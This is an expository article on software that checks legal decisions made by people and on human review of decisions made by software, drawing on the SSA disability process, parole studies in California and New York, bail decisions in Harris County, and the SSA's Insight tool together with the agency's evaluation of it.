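# Automated checking of human legal decisions and human review of automated legal decisions

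## The two designs and what counts as a wrong decision

Courts, parole boards, immigration tribunals and benefit agencies decide individual cases under law, such as whether a prisoner goes free, a refugee may stay, or a sick worker gets a pension. People and software can share this work in two opposite orders. In a machine check, a person decides, and software then examines the finished or draft decision and marks possible errors. In human review, software decides, and a person then examines the result and can change it. In both designs, the first decision is the one that stands unless the second step changes it. Much of the difference between the designs depends on whether a person or software made that first decision.

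### One claim through both designs

A fifty-year-old warehouse worker with a damaged spine, for example, might apply for disability benefits from the US Social Security Administration (SSA). To qualify, she must have a medical condition that will last at least a year, or end in death, and that leaves her unable to do "any substantial gainful activity". The agency decides in five steps, which *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes. At step one it refuses anyone who is already doing substantial work, and at step two anyone whose condition is not severe or lasting enough. At step three it allows the claim if the condition is as severe as one of roughly 200 listed impairments. For everyone else it assesses "residual functional capacity", which is what the person can still do despite the condition. At step four it refuses the claim if she can still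 do her old job, and at step five if she can do some other job that exists in significant numbers, given her age, schooling and experience.

Under a machine check, an examiner reads the medical file, concludes that the woman can no longer lift boxes but could do seated work, and drafts a refusal at step five. Software then processes the draft and whatever data the agency has recorded about the claim. It has no access to the woman or to anything the examiner noticed but left out. Suppose the draft limits her to occasional use of her hands, but the job it names needs constant use of them. The software flags the draft as possibly wrong. The examiner or a supervisor reads the flag and either corrects the draft or dismisses the flag. If neither acts, the refusal stands as the examiner wrote it. The SSA's Insight software checks draft decisions in roughly this way.

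In an imaginary agency that automates the same test, the order is reversed, so software decides first and a person reviews the decision. The software takes the coded medical data, her age and her work history, runs the five steps and issues the refusal. Depending on how the agency built the system, the reviewer might see the whole file or only the result and a short summary. With only the summary, the reviewer can do little except confirm the result. The reviewer formally has the final say, but if the reviewer does nothing, the software's refusal stands. Some systems bring in a reviewer only if the affected person asks for one, which is known as review on request. Under that arrangement, the software's decision becomes final if she doesn't ask.

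A person can have the last word in both designs, but they differ in which decision stands if nobody acts. Under a machine check, the human judgment stands, and under human review, the computed result does.

### Decision support, the case in between

In decision support, a third and much more familiar arrangement, software gives advice before a person makes the first decision. The best-known examples are the risk scores that some American judges receive when they decide on bail or sentence. A current example is the processing of veterans' benefits claims. Robles (2026) reports that officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs say AI will not replace human claims processors. Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic member of Congress, says some employees report that claims-processing technologies produce incorrect information.

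Those employees are in much the same position as a human reviewer. They have a machine's output and a case file, and they can accept the output or depart from it, which is called an override. People in both settings risk accepting the output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Evidence about decision support is therefore relevant to human review, where direct evidence is harder to find. The comparison is imperfect because a judge with a risk score still has to decide every case, whereas a reviewer can let a result through by doing nothing. If anything, reviewers are likely to correct less than judges do.

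In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish three questions that debates about these tools often conflate: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens to decisions when a judge receives its advice. A tool may outperform judges and still improve nothing because judges disregard it. Judges can consider things outside the recorded data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, which is why people hope a human will catch what a machine misses. But irrelevant factors such as fatigue can also influence them. In the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Human review should be assessed by how well the reviewer and the software perform together, which cannot be inferred from the software's accuracy or the reviewer's competence.

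### Mass adjudication and the ladder of appeals

Most of the decisions discussed here come from mass adjudication, in which one agency decides a very large number of individual cases. Examples include immigration, veterans' benefits and patents. The SSA's disability system is the largest such system in the United States. Glaze and colleagues report that it paid over $200 billion to 18 million people in the 2020 fiscal year, and that a successful claim is worth around $270,000 over a lifetime, plus health coverage.

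Federal regulations (published online as the eCFR) set the order of decisions and appeals. An examiner in a state office makes the initial determination. If the examiner refuses the claim, the claimant can ask the state office to reconsider it, and can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official who considers the claim afresh and can take new evidence. The claimant can next appeal to the Appeals Council, the last level inside the agency, and then to the federal courts. The Appeals Council or a court may also remand a case, which means sending it back for a new decision, normally by an administrative law judge and not by the state examiner who first refused it. The whole process can take several years, according to the Social Security Administration's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program*. Nearly 110,000 applicants died between 2008 and 2019 before they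 had a final answer.

The claimant must request each level of appeal. Under *20 C.F.R. Subpart J*, a claimant who misses the time limit loses the right to further review, in the agency or in court, unless there was good cause for the delay. The ordinary appeals system is therefore already a form of review on request, even without software.

Among workers who applied in 2020, the state offices made 1,175,098 initial medical decisions and refused 780,555 claims, according to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024*. Reconsideration covered 406,808 claims, about half the number refused, and allowed 12.7% of them. At a hearing or above, the agency decided 269,303 claims and allowed 53.1%. Together, the later stages turned about a quarter of the original refusals into allowances.

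The 53.1% figure does not measure how often examiners wrongly refuse people, because claimants who persist for years probably have stronger cases than those who give up, and the judge may have medical evidence that the examiner never had. Some of those who gave up may also have had strong claims but been too ill or too badly advised to go on. The success rate also depends on how appeals are counted. In Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the SSA's separate programme for people with little money, 72.9% of the adults who applied in 2020 and lost at reconsideration appealed further. Of the decided appeals, 37.9% succeeded, but *Single-Year Tables Consistent With the 2025 SSI Annual Report* (Social Security Administration, 2025) counts an appeal as denied if it ended because the claimant filed late or missed the hearing.

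No court or agency can afford to review every decision, as Laqueur and Copus (2020) argue in *Machines Finding Injustice*, and the usual ways of choosing cases are poor. Fees, paperwork and delay make people screen their own appeals, but also keep out those who cannot pay or wait. The alternative is a quick preliminary review, often by staff who are not judges, which costs money and introduces its own mistakes.

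Claimants hardly ever appeal decisions in their favour, but the SSA reviews some of them without being asked. By law, it must review at least half of the state offices' disability insurance allowances before they take effect (Social Security Administration, 2020). For the 2024 fiscal year, the agency estimated that such reviews would turn 1.2% of the adult SSI allowances under review into denials. This is far below the 53.1% above, but claimants chose to seek one kind of review while the agency selected the cases for the other, and the two are meant to catch opposite mistakes. The rate at which reviews change decisions is therefore weak evidence of how often the original decisions were wrong.

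### Four meanings of "wrong"

What would better evidence be evidence of? Lawyers and researchers call a decision wrong in at least four senses.

A decision can be wrong because it breaks a rule. To make its own work more consistent, the Appeals Council defined a good decision as one that gets the facts right, follows adequate procedure, rests on the evidence in the file and complies with agency policy. Anyone with the file can apply this test, and software can apply its more definite parts. But many policies are open to interpretation, and a decision that breaks a rule can still reach the right result. The SSA's appeals office studied its adjudicators' errors and found that nearly all were inadvertent. Glaze and colleagues attribute these errors to adjudicators skipping prescribed steps, which usually still leads to a compliant result but occasionally does not.

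Reversal by a higher body is one measure of a wrong decision. It carries the legal system's authority, but it is unreliable. Reviewers differ, so a remand rate partly reflects who reviewed the cases. A reviewer may also remand a case because the reasoning was faulty, without settling whether the claimant is disabled. And when the hearing brings new evidence, the judge can be right to allow a claim that the examiner was right to refuse on the earlier file.

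A decision may count as wrong because most fellow deciders would disagree with it. Laqueur and Copus adopt this standard because, they argue, law rarely supplies an objectively correct answer and appeals exist to enforce the consensus view. In their example, a statistical model built from a court's past decisions gives an asylum claim a 0.95 probability of success. A judge who refuses the claim has made an outlier decision, because most colleagues would have granted it. Any body that keeps records can apply this standard, but the standard misses mistakes that deciders share. If most examiners discount chronic pain, the one who takes it seriously becomes the outlier. Laqueur and Copus defend the consensus with Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a majority of independent voters is more likely to be right than a single voter if the voters are, on average, right more often than not. That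 condition is in dispute where a prejudice is common. The standard also gives no answer when colleagues would split evenly.

Finally, a later event can show that a prediction behind the decision failed, as when a released defendant misses court or the police arrest a parolee again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concentrate on criminal risk assessment partly because such events give a fairly clear benchmark, but the benchmark has flaws. A parole board learns what happened only to the prisoners it released, so it can't check its forecasts for those it kept in prison. This is called the selective labels problem. Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime, and they are higher where there are more police. Nor is a single failed forecast necessarily a mistake, since an event with a 10% risk should happen about one time in ten. In most areas of law, no later event can show whether a decision was right,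 such as a decision about whether someone breached a contract or was entitled to disability benefits.

These standards can conflict in a single case. Laqueur and Copus mention a parole case in which the predicted chance of a grant is 0.1. Suppose the board grants parole anyway, but its written decision omits a factor that its regulations require it to discuss. A reviewing body considers the omission harmless and lets the grant stand, and the man then goes ten years without an arrest. The decision was wrong by two of the standards, because the board broke a rule and about nine in ten of its members' colleagues would have refused parole. It was right by the other two, because no higher body reversed it and the forecast behind it proved correct. If the board had refused parole, the man's later life could not have shown that the refusal was wrong.

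Any comparison of the designs therefore has to start with a standard for what counts as an error. A tool that finds rule violations in draft disability decisions and a risk score that predicts arrests better than judges do may both "reduce error", but they reduce different kinds of error, so the two reductions can't be compared directly.

### Counting errors and flags

Once an evaluator has defined "wrong decision", the arithmetic is simple. In an invented example, an agency runs a machine check on 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong.

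| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The share of errors caught is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The 90 flags on right decisions are false flags. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 60 out of 150, or 40%, so a reviewer who works through the flagged decisions will find nothing wrong in three out of five.

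Accuracy, the proportion of all cases that the software sorts correctly, is a poor measure here. The software in the table is 87% accurate, but software that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate and catch no errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that always predicts that they won't is right more than 95% of the time.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the same software, which catches 60% of errors and flags one right decision in ten, is used at an agency where only 20 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, it catches 12 errors and wrongly flags 98 right decisions. Precision drops to about 11%. The agency can raise the threshold for flagging a case, but the software will then miss more errors. Statistics cannot determine where to set the threshold, because that depends on a judgment about whose mistakes matter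 more.

The same table describes human review if overrides replace flags. The important difference is that overriding a correct decision produces a wrong one, while a false flag takes time to read and does harm only if the reader acts on it.

In real agencies, the row of unflagged decisions is hard to fill in. Reviewers routinely read the flagged cases and can report precision from them. To estimate the share of errors caught, someone also has to read a random sample of the decisions the software did not flag.

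## How software finds suspect human decisions

Software that checks a legal decision has to compare it with something, and the choice of comparison largely determines which errors the software can find. It can compare the decision's text with a list of rules, the outcome with colleagues' decisions in similar cases, or the forecast behind the decision with later events. Language models can also compare the decision, more loosely, with everything else in the file.

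### Rule checks on the text

Before a rule check can run, someone has to turn each legal requirement into a test with a definite answer, such as whether the draft decision contains a finding on the claimant's past work. The software takes in the draft and the agency's recorded data about the case, finds the relevant passages, converts them into values it can compare, and applies the tests one by one. It then lists the failed tests, each tied to a passage. Some tests check for missing findings, and others for contradictions, like the one between the warehouse worker's limited use of her hands and the job the examiner thought she could do.

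Software can find some suspect decisions by checking for contradictory entries on a form. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bail form from Harris County, Texas, with more than one type of bail order marked. The county's data recorded a release without cash bail, but the magistrate's written reasons supported the opposite decision. A rule allowing only one marked box per form would have caught the mistake. A reviewer can easily check this kind of flag by looking at the two conflicting entries.

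Free text is harder for software to analyse. In *The Recon Approach* (2021), Bell, Hong and colleagues tried to extract facts from parole hearing transcripts. Their software could find the presiding commissioner's name, but it had trouble determining whether the prisoner had been on drugs during the crime, because drugs also come up in discussions of family history, prison misconduct and dealing. Even finding the date of the last disciplinary report requires the software to identify every report, date each one and pick the latest. A mistake at any step can make the software flag a sound decision or miss a flawed one.

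Even if extraction were perfect, a larger gap would remain, because a rule check does not test whether a finding is true. If an examiner wrongly believes that a claimant can sit for six hours, and says so consistently throughout the draft, the draft passes every check. Bell and colleagues describe a prisoner who gave the same account of his crime at two parole hearings. The first commissioner refused parole and said that the prisoner was contesting part of the offence, while the second granted it and said that he was not. Each decision might have looked sound until someone compared the two.

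### Scoring outliers

Laqueur and Copus propose comparing outcomes instead of texts. Their input is a table of past decisions with one row per case, giving the recorded facts and the outcome, coded 1 for a grant and 0 for a denial. The analyst first removes the columns that should have no bearing on the result, such as the judge assigned, the time of day and the results of the judge's previous few cases. A machine-learning program then searches the remaining columns for whatever combination best predicts the outcome. For a case with facts x, it gives a predicted grant rate p(x) between 0 and 1. If d is the actual decision, the score is

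score = |d − p(x)|.

The court reviews its decisions in order of score, highest first. In the asylum example, where the predicted grant rate is 0.95, a grant scores |1 − 0.95| = 0.05 and needs no further review. A denial scores |0 − 0.95| = 0.95 and is among the first reviewed. Laqueur and Copus call this score the "degree of error" and interpret it as the estimated share of judges who would have decided the other way.

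That interpretation depends on leaving the judge's identity out of the model. If a court assigns cases at random, harsh and lenient judges hear the same mix of cases, so the average outcome for a kind of case is also an average over judges. Without random assignment, the average can reflect only some of the judges. If one harsh judge hears every case from a town, the model will attribute the town's low grant rate to its cases, and that judge's refusals will look normal.

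Laqueur and Copus explain the ranking with three imaginary types of case, X, Y and Z.

| Type | Share of favourable rulings | Score of a favourable ruling | Score of an unfavourable ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Y | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Z | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The unlucky 10% in type X drew a harsh judge, a judge in a harsh mood, or a judge who felt that five favourable rulings in a row were enough. The rulings against them go to the top of the list, along with those for the lucky 10% in type Y. Two randomly chosen judges would disagree about a type X case 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and about a type Z case half the time, yet no ruling in a type Z case scores above 0.5. The method therefore helps people who lost where the court has a clear norm, but does little where the result depends most on the judge. Laqueur and Copus, citing Copus's article *Statistical Precedent*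 (2020), suggest that type Z cases may be the right ones to review if a court aims to develop the law.

Laqueur and Copus also recommend training the model on the lower court's decisions, even if a different body reviews them, because the lower court provides many more decisions to learn from and the model is then used on the same kind of cases it was trained on. The threshold for flagging a decision can depend on how much the reviewers must defer to the first decider. Laqueur and Copus mention 0.5 for reviewers who decide afresh and 0.8 for those who may intervene only if the decision was clearly wrong.

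Good screening can make up for poor reviewing. Laqueur and Copus point out that if the software flagged only errors, reviewers could reduce errors by tossing coins. But coin tossing helps only if most of the flagged decisions are wrong. In the earlier invented example, 60 of the 150 flagged decisions were wrong, so reviewers who tossed coins would correct about 30 of them and reverse about 45 of the 90 that were right.

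### Why trust the majority?

Part of the case for using colleagues as the standard is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, decide independently, and each has probability p of being right. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. If p is 0.6, a single judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three 65%, a majority of eleven about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If p is 0.4, the same arithmetic works in reverse, and a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

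The outlier method therefore works only if p is above one half for the kind of case being checked. Examiners who are right in 80% of all claims might be right in only 40% of claims about chronic pain, and the method would then flag the better decisions in those claims.

The independence of the votes is also doubtful, because judges in one court share training, precedents and often the same thin file. If a misleading medical report would persuade nearly all of them, a hundred votes provide little more evidence than one. Laqueur and Copus want the model to simulate every judge voting several times on every case, in good moods and bad, but a real case usually gets only one first decision. The model takes the other "votes" from different cases that look similar in the data.

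A deeper problem with the argument is that the theorem is about voters trying to find an answer that is correct whatever they think. Laqueur and Copus's standard makes the majority right by definition, so the theorem adds nothing. If the law does have a correct answer, the theorem can help the argument, but only if someone shows that judges find that answer more often than not. Their other argument avoids this problem. By counting every judge equally, a court can enforce its collective view without having to say whose judgment is best.

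### When the data leave something out

The outlier score treats two cases as alike if their recorded facts are alike. Suppose a hundred asylum claims look the same in a court's database and judges grant 95 of them. The five refusals each score 0.95. But all five applicants may have already settled safely in another country, which the database doesn't record. If so, every other judge would have refused them too, and all five flags are false.

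Manchanda and colleagues analysed 22,361 bail decisions made by 21 magistrates in Harris County between 2020 and 2025. In each case, the magistrate chose between a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, and a secured bond, which requires money. The researchers modelled each magistrate with decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as the defendant's age and pending cases. They generated every small tree that predicted the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best one, then picked out the decisions that none of these trees predicted correctly. The share of such decisions ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates and was about 18% overall.

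The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these decisions and traced every one to a mistake on the form or to information missing from their data. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. In another example, a magistrate released only one of two defendants with the same recorded charge because the other's assault was much more violent. These decisions departed from a magistrate's own habits, not from colleagues' views, so the exercise doesn't directly test Laqueur and Copus's method. The researchers also relied on the magistrates' written reasons, and a magistrate can give a respectable reason for an arbitrary decision. Still, flagging these cases would have alerted a court to problems with its data more than to problems with its magistrates' decisions.

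Clerical errors cause particular trouble where judges agree most. If judges grant 990 of 1,000 claims and clerks record 2% of outcomes the wrong way round, the database will contain about 30 refusals, of which about 20 were really grants. About two-thirds of the refusals that software flags would then be clerical errors. Finding them is useful, but a court that counted them as unjust refusals would greatly overestimate how often its judges err.

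Manchanda and colleagues also asked how far magistrates follow simple formulas. After they set aside the unexplained cases, decision trees at most five questions deep matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. This figure overstates how well the formulas fit, because the researchers had already removed cases that the formulas got wrong. For a magistrate with the average share of removed cases, 85% of the remainder is only about 70% of all decisions.

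The formulas differed from one magistrate to another. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time. For one pair of magistrates, the models predicted opposite decisions in 305 of 326 cases in which the defendant was 24 or younger, faced a charge of assaulting a family member and had at most one earlier warrant. An outlier method would find few clear norms in such a court, because many of its cases would be close to type Z. Comparing magistrates with their own past decisions would not solve this, because a magistrate who is always harsh with young defendants would look consistent.

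### The Recon Approach to parole

Richer data would remove some of these false flags. Bell and colleagues, a team of legal scholars and computer scientists, look for it in hearing transcripts. Their Recon Approach is named for both "reconnaissance", the study of patterns across all of a body's decisions, and "reconsideration", the flagging of individual cases for a second look.

Bell and colleagues began with California's parole board, which holds about 6,000 hearings a year. Under state law, the board must normally grant release unless the prisoner poses an unreasonable risk to public safety. The regulations list fifteen rather vague factors, such as whether the crime showed "an exceptionally callous disregard for human suffering". Most hearing transcripts run 100 to 150 pages, and earlier researchers coded at most about 750 by hand. Bell's team obtained 35,105 transcripts, covering 2007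 to 2019, through records requests and a lawsuit.

In their design, people first read a sample of transcripts and answer set questions about each one. This took about forty minutes per transcript. A language-processing program learns from their answers and extracts about fifty facts from each remaining transcript, such as the crime, the years served, the courses completed and the date of the last disciplinary report. The software then finds each case's "nearest neighbours", the cases with the most similar facts. In the team's hypothetical example, the board grants parole to 90% of prisoners who have served over 25 years, completed over 15 programmes and had no disciplinary report for five years. The software would flag the refusals in this group. A refusal takes 120 days to become final, so a reviewer has time to act on the flag.

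A set of neighbours gives the reviewer real cases to compare, which a score alone does not. But someone must decide which facts make two prisoners alike, and the data may not show which choice is right. Bell and colleagues fitted two decision trees to the same sample of hearings. One began with whether a psychologist had rated the prisoner low risk, and the other with whether the prisoner had a disciplinary report in the last five years. The two trees predicted the board's decisions about equally well, but they describe the board's reasoning differently and could lead the software to flag different decisions.

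Bell and colleagues worry most that flagging alone could entrench a bias that board members share. In an invented example, the board grants parole to 90% of white prisoners with a certain record and to 60% of Black prisoners with the same record. On Laqueur and Copus's scale, a refused white prisoner scores 0.9 and a refused Black prisoner 0.6. If reviewers have time only for scores above 0.8, they will see only white prisoners' cases, although the board refused Black prisoners four times as often. The problem grows if the software also learns from the reviewers' corrections. Those corrections mostly confirm its flags on white prisoners' cases, so it flags even fewer Black prisoners' cases.

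Leaving race out of the data helps only if no other fact stands in for it. *Project Recon* (Hong, 2023), a doctoral thesis that extended the California work, found that ethnicity predicted the psychologist's risk rating, which was itself the strongest case-related predictor of parole. Black and Latino prisoners also had a privately hired lawyer in about 18% of hearings, compared with 27% for white prisoners.

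As a remedy, Bell and colleagues propose studying and publishing the overall pattern of decisions whenever software flags cases. If the pattern shows a racial gap, the software can examine every Black prisoner's case and flag those where the predicted decision would change if the prisoner were not Black. It can also look for outliers within each racial group, so that each group's share of reviews matches its share of the prison population. This remedy requires data on race and can correct only the biases someone has thought to look for.

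Bell and colleagues want prisoners, lawyers, board members and others to help choose the facts that the software extracts, and want the team to publish the list, including the facts it rejected and why. Software that learns from corrections handles rare but important facts especially poorly, because it will favour whatever matters in many cases. Reviewers should also periodically compare the flagged cases with a random selection. If they reverse more of the random cases than of the flagged ones, the software needs changing.

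Hong did much of the reconnaissance in a thesis. Annotators coded 55 facts in 688 hearings, and software could then extract 18 of those facts at close to human accuracy from all 34,993 hearings with a known outcome. Some mistakes were mundane, such as missing a prisoner's college courses in a transcript that mentioned them once and a high-school equivalency certificate four times. With the extracted facts, Hong's statistical model ranked a randomly chosen successful hearing above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 82% of the time, compared with 73% when it used only data from the prison department's tables and the transcripts' title pages.

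The results suggest that parole depends a good deal on the luck of which commissioner hears the case. Commissioners near the lenient end of the range had granted parole in 34% of their earlier hearings, and those near the harsh end in under 5%. After adjusting for the other facts, Hong found that drawing a lenient commissioner rather than a harsh one multiplied the odds of parole by 2.8. A privately hired lawyer roughly doubled the odds, while the presence of a prosecutor cut them by about 30%. Some of this may reflect differences between prisoners that the model left out, since people with strong cases may be more willing to pay for a lawyer. The finding about commissioners has better support because Hong compared commissioners who sat at the same prison in the same year, where assignment is plausibly close to random. Even then, 14 of the 52 had grant rates that chance could not easily explain.

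Hong left the flagging tool for future work, so the thesis does not measure how many flags reviewers would uphold. A transcript is also an incomplete record of what influenced the board. Laqueur and Venancio, who analysed over 8,000 transcripts from the same board in *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*, note that commissioners deliberate in private. The commissioners can also draw on prison files and letters of support, which a transcript may barely mention.

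### Comparing decisions with later events

Later events can sometimes reveal a mistake that most members of a board make. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, used arrest records to evaluate New York's parole board. They trained a model on 4,168 men the board released between 2012 and 2015, using 91 facts about each man, such as age, criminal history and time in prison. The model combines several prediction methods and gives more weight to those that predict more accurately for men left out of the training data. It estimates each man's chance of any arrest, and of an arrest for a violent felony, within three years of release.

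Laqueur and Copus then ranked all the men who came before the board by predicted risk, including those it refused. They calculated what would have happened if the board had released the same number of men but chosen those with the lowest risk, and how many it could have released without raising either arrest rate. The table gives their estimates for 2015. The last column assumes that the refused men were twice as dangerous as the model predicted.

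| | Board's decisions | Release by risk, if predictions are accurate | Release by risk, if refused men's risk is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest, same number released | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest, same number released | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Release rate with no rise in arrest rates | 20% | 80% | 49% |

Even on the cautious assumption, the board could have more than doubled its release rate. Laqueur and Copus estimate that it could have removed the racial gap in release rates at the same time, with almost no reduction in the overall release rate.

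The table includes the cautious column because of the selective labels problem. Commissioners may have noticed something missing from the data, such as a threatening manner, and rightly refused to release men who looked safe in the records. The model, trained only on released men, would then underestimate the risk posed by the men they refused. Laqueur and Copus looked for signs of this in three ways.

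One check covered 3,642 men whom the board refused and then heard again within the study period. If hidden facts had counted heavily against these men, the board should have released fewer of them the second time than a model of its decisions predicted. The model predicted 20%, and the board released 24%. This suggests that hidden facts did not count heavily against them, but the men may have changed in the meantime, and the check did not measure whether they were dangerous.

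More direct evidence came from 6,784 men whom the board refused parole but who left prison when their sentences ran out. The model predicted their overall arrests well. It predicted that police would arrest 9% of them for violent felonies, but the actual figure was 11.7%, or 30% higher. The group excludes men with a maximum sentence of life, because their sentences never run out, so the test provides little evidence about some of the prisoners with the most serious convictions.

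The last test used a sudden change in the board's behaviour. In 2017, after critical press coverage and the appointment of new commissioners, the release rate rose to 31%, so the board was probably freeing men it would previously have refused. The predicted and actual rates of violent arrest within a year were both 3%. The rate for arrests of any kind was 17.6%, compared with a predicted 15%. If the extra men account for the whole difference, their risk was about 50% higher than predicted. Both shortfalls are well below the 100% that Laqueur and Copus allow for in their cautious estimates.

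The study is strong evidence that the board did not release people mainly according to risk, but weaker evidence that it decided wrongly. A 2011 amendment told the board to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, but the board may still weigh other things, such as the seriousness of the crime. Only about 1% of the paroled men convicted of second-degree murder were rearrested for a violent offence, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. A board that keeps a low-risk murderer in prison may be misjudging the risk, punishing the crime or protecting itself from bad publicity. Laqueur and Copus say they can't tell which, and that their study evaluates the law as well as the board to the extent that the law allows considerations other than risk.

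The same model could flag any refusal of a prisoner with a low predicted risk, though it would sometimes contradict the outlier method. If nearly all commissioners would refuse a low-risk man because of a murder he committed thirty years ago, the outlier method gives the refusal a low score, while the risk model flags it. A reviewer would have to decide whether the law permits refusal on that ground before using either method's result. The risk model has no counterpart in disability or contract cases, because no later event settles whether the decision was right.

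### Language models as checkers

A language model can make some of these comparisons without a hand-written rule for each one. A court or agency gives it the draft decision, the case file and the relevant law, and asks it to list in ordinary language any contradictions, skipped steps and findings unsupported by the file. Each objection should quote the relevant passages so that a person can check it. This could catch errors that a fixed rule would miss, such as citing a doctor's report accurately but ignoring the next paragraph, where the doctor withdraws the conclusion.

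The length of transcripts used to be a major obstacle. In 2021 Bell and colleagues wrote that existing techniques worked on passages of about 500 to 1,000 words, far shorter than a parole transcript. To work within this limit, Hong used one program to pick out the relevant passage and another to answer a question about it. Current models can process a whole transcript at once, but the input still has to contain the evidence. If an examiner never asked for a hospital record, the model can at most flag that something seems to be missing.

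Language models can also find anomalies without being told what to look for. A model assigns a probability to each word given the words around it, so software can flag passages that are very improbable in context. An early tool described by Bell and colleagues flagged a parole hearing in which a commissioner called a prisoner a "smart ass". Such a flag may reveal unfair treatment that no database of outcomes records, but it may also be misleading. Someone who knew parole hearings had to pick out the useful flags.

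Hong's work on a related task suggests how to test these checkers. Hong used language models to find mistakes that human annotators had made in labelling short texts, such as a favourable film review marked as negative. The software flagged labels that fitted the model's predictions poorly. Much of the earlier research had used artificial errors, which Hong describes as relatively easy to identify, so Hong built test sets with more realistic ones. Tests on legal decisions also need realistic errors. A tester can delete a finding or change a date and count how often the model detects the change, but an examiner who gives too little weight to a claimant's pain leaves a coherent draft with no missing finding or altered date to detect.

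False flags from language models can take longer to dismiss than those from simple rules. A reviewer can see at a glance that a rule has wrongly reported two ticked boxes, but may need an hour to refute a fluent objection to a medical finding. If the examiner wrote the draft with a similar model, the checker may also repeat that model's mistakes. To measure either problem, an agency would need to have experienced people decide a random sample of real cases afresh, without seeing the model's objections, and then compare their decisions with its flags.

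## Machine checks in use in the United States and China

The SSA and courts in China already run machine checks on real cases. The SSA's Insight software compares disability decisions with the agency's rules. The Chinese systems mostly compare a judge's draft with earlier judgments, so they are closer to the outlier method. The American and Chinese systems also differ in what the decider must do when the software flags a problem, and that probably matters more than the technology.

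### How Insight reads a disability decision

Insight came from the SSA's appeals office, which supports the Appeals Council and had already spent years making agency policy definite enough for software to apply. According to Glaze and colleagues, members of the Council mapped the rules as a decision tree covering about 2,000 decision types, and the office made hundreds of changes to the manual for hearings and appeals. The office also recorded why the Council and the courts remanded cases, so it knew which mistakes were common. An employee who worked on cases then proposed Insight to the agency's leaders and got time away from legal work to build it.

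Disability decisions are unusually easy for software to read because staff write them from a template that sets out the five steps in order. The finding on past work, for example, is in roughly the same place each time. Insight extracts the findings and reasons from the text, then retrieves information about the claimant, such as date of birth and earlier claims, from the agency's case system. It runs roughly 30 checks on the combined data, using fixed rules and statistical models trained on past decisions that staff labelled. Each flag includes links to the relevant policy.

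One check compares any age-related rule in the decision with the claimant's date of birth. If the draft about the fifty-year-old warehouse worker cites the rule for people under fifty, the check can find the mistake using the birth date in the case system, even if the text alone looks correct. SSA guidelines combine age with schooling, work history and remaining capacity to direct a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled", so she could lose her claim if the draft uses the wrong age bracket.

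Insight also does some clerical work. It calculates the deadline for an appeal, allowing for weekends and federal holidays, and warns the user if the appeal looks late. It can fill in the form an analyst uses to write up a case. These features may save time even when the software flags nothing.

State examiners do not use Insight, so no one would run it on the warehouse worker's case until she had lost twice and gone to a hearing. The administrative law judge decides the claim and instructs a decision writer, who drafts the text. The writer runs Insight on the draft and can fix a problem before the judge issues the decision. If the worker loses and appeals, an analyst at the appeals office runs Insight on the issued decision, then recommends that an appellate judge or appeals officer leave the decision alone, change it or remand the case. Insight does not recommend an outcome at either stage,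 and its interface includes a reminder that a flag is only a starting point for the user's own analysis.

### The agency's studies

In January 2017 the appeals office let four branches try Insight. Forty-six analysts used it on 660 hearing decisions, and most respondents called the flags accurate and useful. That August the office offered the software to all its analysts and adjudicators (the appellate judges and appeals officers who act on analysts' recommendations). It then studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months. The SSA's inspector general reported the results in a 2019 audit, *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies*.

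Analysts who used Insight recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not. Their cases took an average of 4.7 fewer days, and adjudicators returned 12.6% of them for more work because of quality problems, compared with 21.5% of the cases analysed without Insight.

In these returns, the adjudicator sends the file back to the analyst who wrote it up, rather than remanding it to the judge who held the hearing. The study therefore measures how well analysts reviewed hearing decisions and does not show whether the hearing decisions improved.

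Analysts decided for themselves when to use Insight, and used it about 55 to 60% of the time. This makes the comparison weaker than if the office had chosen the cases at random. Careful analysts may have been more willing to try a second check, and adjudicators return fewer of their cases anyway. In an invented example where Insight has no effect, adjudicators return 10% of careful analysts' cases and 25% of everyone else's. If careful analysts handle 80% of the cases that go through Insight and a quarter of the rest, the return rates are 13% for cases that go through Insight and about 21% for the others, which is close to the gap the office found.

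The choice of cases could mislead in the same way. If analysts skipped Insight for long, messy files, those files would take longer and be returned more often whether or not the software helped. As late as November 2018, staff were not using Insight on dismissals or partially favourable decisions. Unless the study excluded such cases, they appeared only in the group without Insight. The office did remove some unrelated delays, such as referrals to medical staff, before calculating the 4.7 days.

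The higher error count is also ambiguous, because analysts might have recorded false flags as errors. The lower return rate makes this less likely, since adjudicators would presumably return files full of mistaken objections. But adjudicators used Insight themselves about a quarter of the time, and may then have relied on the same flags as the analyst.

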